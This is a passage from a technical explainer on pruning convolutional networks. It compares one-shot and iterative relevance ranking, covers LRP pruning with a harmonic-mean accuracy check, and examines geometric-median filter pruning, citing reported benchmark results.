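A ranking applies to the network on which it was computed, and removing a channel can change it. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the saturated network are both 0.9. Removing either one lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9. If $h_1$ is removed first, removing $h_2$ then lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Activation times gradient for $h_2$ also rises from 0 to 0.9 once $h_1$ is gone, so an engineer who recomputed it at that point would keep $h_2$.

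Recomputing the relevance scores after each deletion doesn't always help. If both activations are exactly 1, deleting $h_1$ leaves the ReLU with an input of zero, where standard software sets the gradient to zero. The new score for $h_2$ is then still zero, although the whole output now depends on it. Measuring the damage from deleting $h_2$ again, with $h_1$ already gone, would reveal this dependence.

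*One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) distinguishes one-shot pruning, which ranks the units once, from iterative pruning, which ranks them again at every step. Molchanov et al. and Bauvin et al. both got better results by updating their scores during pruning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a similar advantage for iterative pruning when a quarter of a language model's layers are removed. But ranking the layers once worked slightly better on a few tests, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The paper suggests this may be because the data used for scoring differed from the test data.

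### LRP with an accuracy check

Recomputing relevance after each round of pruning can even make a bad deletion worse, according to *Accuracy-Preserving CNN Pruning Method under Limited Data Availability* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2025). If pruning removes a filter that the network needs to recognise cats, less of the signal from cat pictures reaches the "cat" output, so LRP has less relevance to pass back from it. The other filters used to recognise cats then score lower in the next round, and pruning removes them too, until the network classifies every picture as a dog.

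The strength of this effect should depend on the value LRP starts from. If the cat logit falls from 10 to 2 and LRP starts from the logit, the total relevance on cat pictures falls to a fifth, while the total on dog pictures stays the same. Starting from 1 for every picture, as Yeom and colleagues did in the original study, should prevent much of this as long as some path to the output still works.

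Yasui and colleagues add an accuracy check to LRP pruning. They use the harmonic mean of the accuracies $A_c$ on the classes in a set $C$:

$$A = \frac{|C|}{\sum_{c\in C} 1/A_c}.$$

If a network gets every dog right and every cat wrong, the ordinary average of its two class accuracies is 50%, but their harmonic mean is zero. The harmonic mean therefore penalises a network that is accurate on one class but not the other.

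At each step, the method removes the 5% of filters with the lowest relevance and checks $A$ on the reference images. If $A$ has fallen, it undoes the step and tries again with half as many filters, halving again if necessary. If even the smallest step lowers $A$, the method protects the lowest-ranked filter and deletes others instead, protecting one more filter each time. After ten attempts, it keeps the version with the highest $A$ and recomputes the relevance.

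Yasui and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For each of five seeds, they picked two ImageNet classes at random and used 30 reference images per class, and they did not fine-tune the networks. Their method kept accuracy higher than the LRP methods of Hatefi and colleagues and Yeom and colleagues on all four networks, with average improvements of up to 25%. On VGG-16, at pruning rates from 60% to 90%, it did better with 10 reference images than the other two did with 30.

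Recomputing relevance without the accuracy check was sometimes better and sometimes worse than ranking once. Adding only the smaller steps helped slightly at pruning rates of about 40% to 60%. Most of the improvement came from protecting low-ranked filters, so some filters with very low relevance were necessary for accuracy.

With the check, reaching a pruning rate of 95% on VGG-16 took one to three hours, depending on the number of reference images, while the other methods took a few minutes. The check is also coarse. One mistake among 30 images changes a class's accuracy by 3.3 points, so it misses smaller damage. The check doesn't depend on LRP, so an engineer could add it to a ranking by weight norm or any other score.

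### Pruning the most replaceable filters

Another approach is to look for redundancy directly. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* proposes deleting the filters with "the most replaceable contribution" instead of the smallest one. For each filter $F_i$ in a layer, the method adds up the distances to all the others,

$$g(F_i) = \sum_j \|F_i - F_j\|_2,$$

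and removes the filters with the lowest totals. These lie closest to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. The reasoning is that a filter near the middle shares most of its information with the rest.

The method can miss duplicates, though, because it removes filters near the middle. Two identical filters far from all the others have large total distances, so the method may keep both, even though an engineer could delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's without changing the network's function. The method also uses no data and ignores the later layers, so it can't detect two quite different filters that make each other unnecessary further on, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do.

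On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy right after pruning was 80.4% with the geometric median and 77.5% with the L1 norm, down from 93.6%. After 40 passes of fine-tuning, the two were equal at 93.2%. After 160 passes, accuracy was 94.0% with the geometric median and 93.3% with the L1 norm.

In the comparison by Safaai and colleagues, however, the geometric median did almost exactly as well as the weight norm on all three networks, with areas of 0.396, 0.561 and 0.315, against 0.393, 0.563 and 0.313. A likely reason is that the two methods often choose the same filters. The squared distance between two filters is

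$$\|F_i - F_j\|^2 = \|F_i\|^2 + \|F_j\|^2 - 2\,F_i\cdot F_j.$$

Filters with hundreds or thousands of weights tend to point in unrelated directions, which makes the last term small. The total distance then depends mainly on the filter's own norm, so the filters nearest the middle are the ones with the smallest norms.

*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, describes two methods that measure redundancy differently. One uses correlations to compare filters across layers. The other finds the most redundant layer and then removes its least important filters, judged for instance by norm. Redundancy scores can become outdated as channels are removed. If two channels are copies of each other and of nothing else, both look replaceable, but once one is deleted, the other is no longer replaceable.
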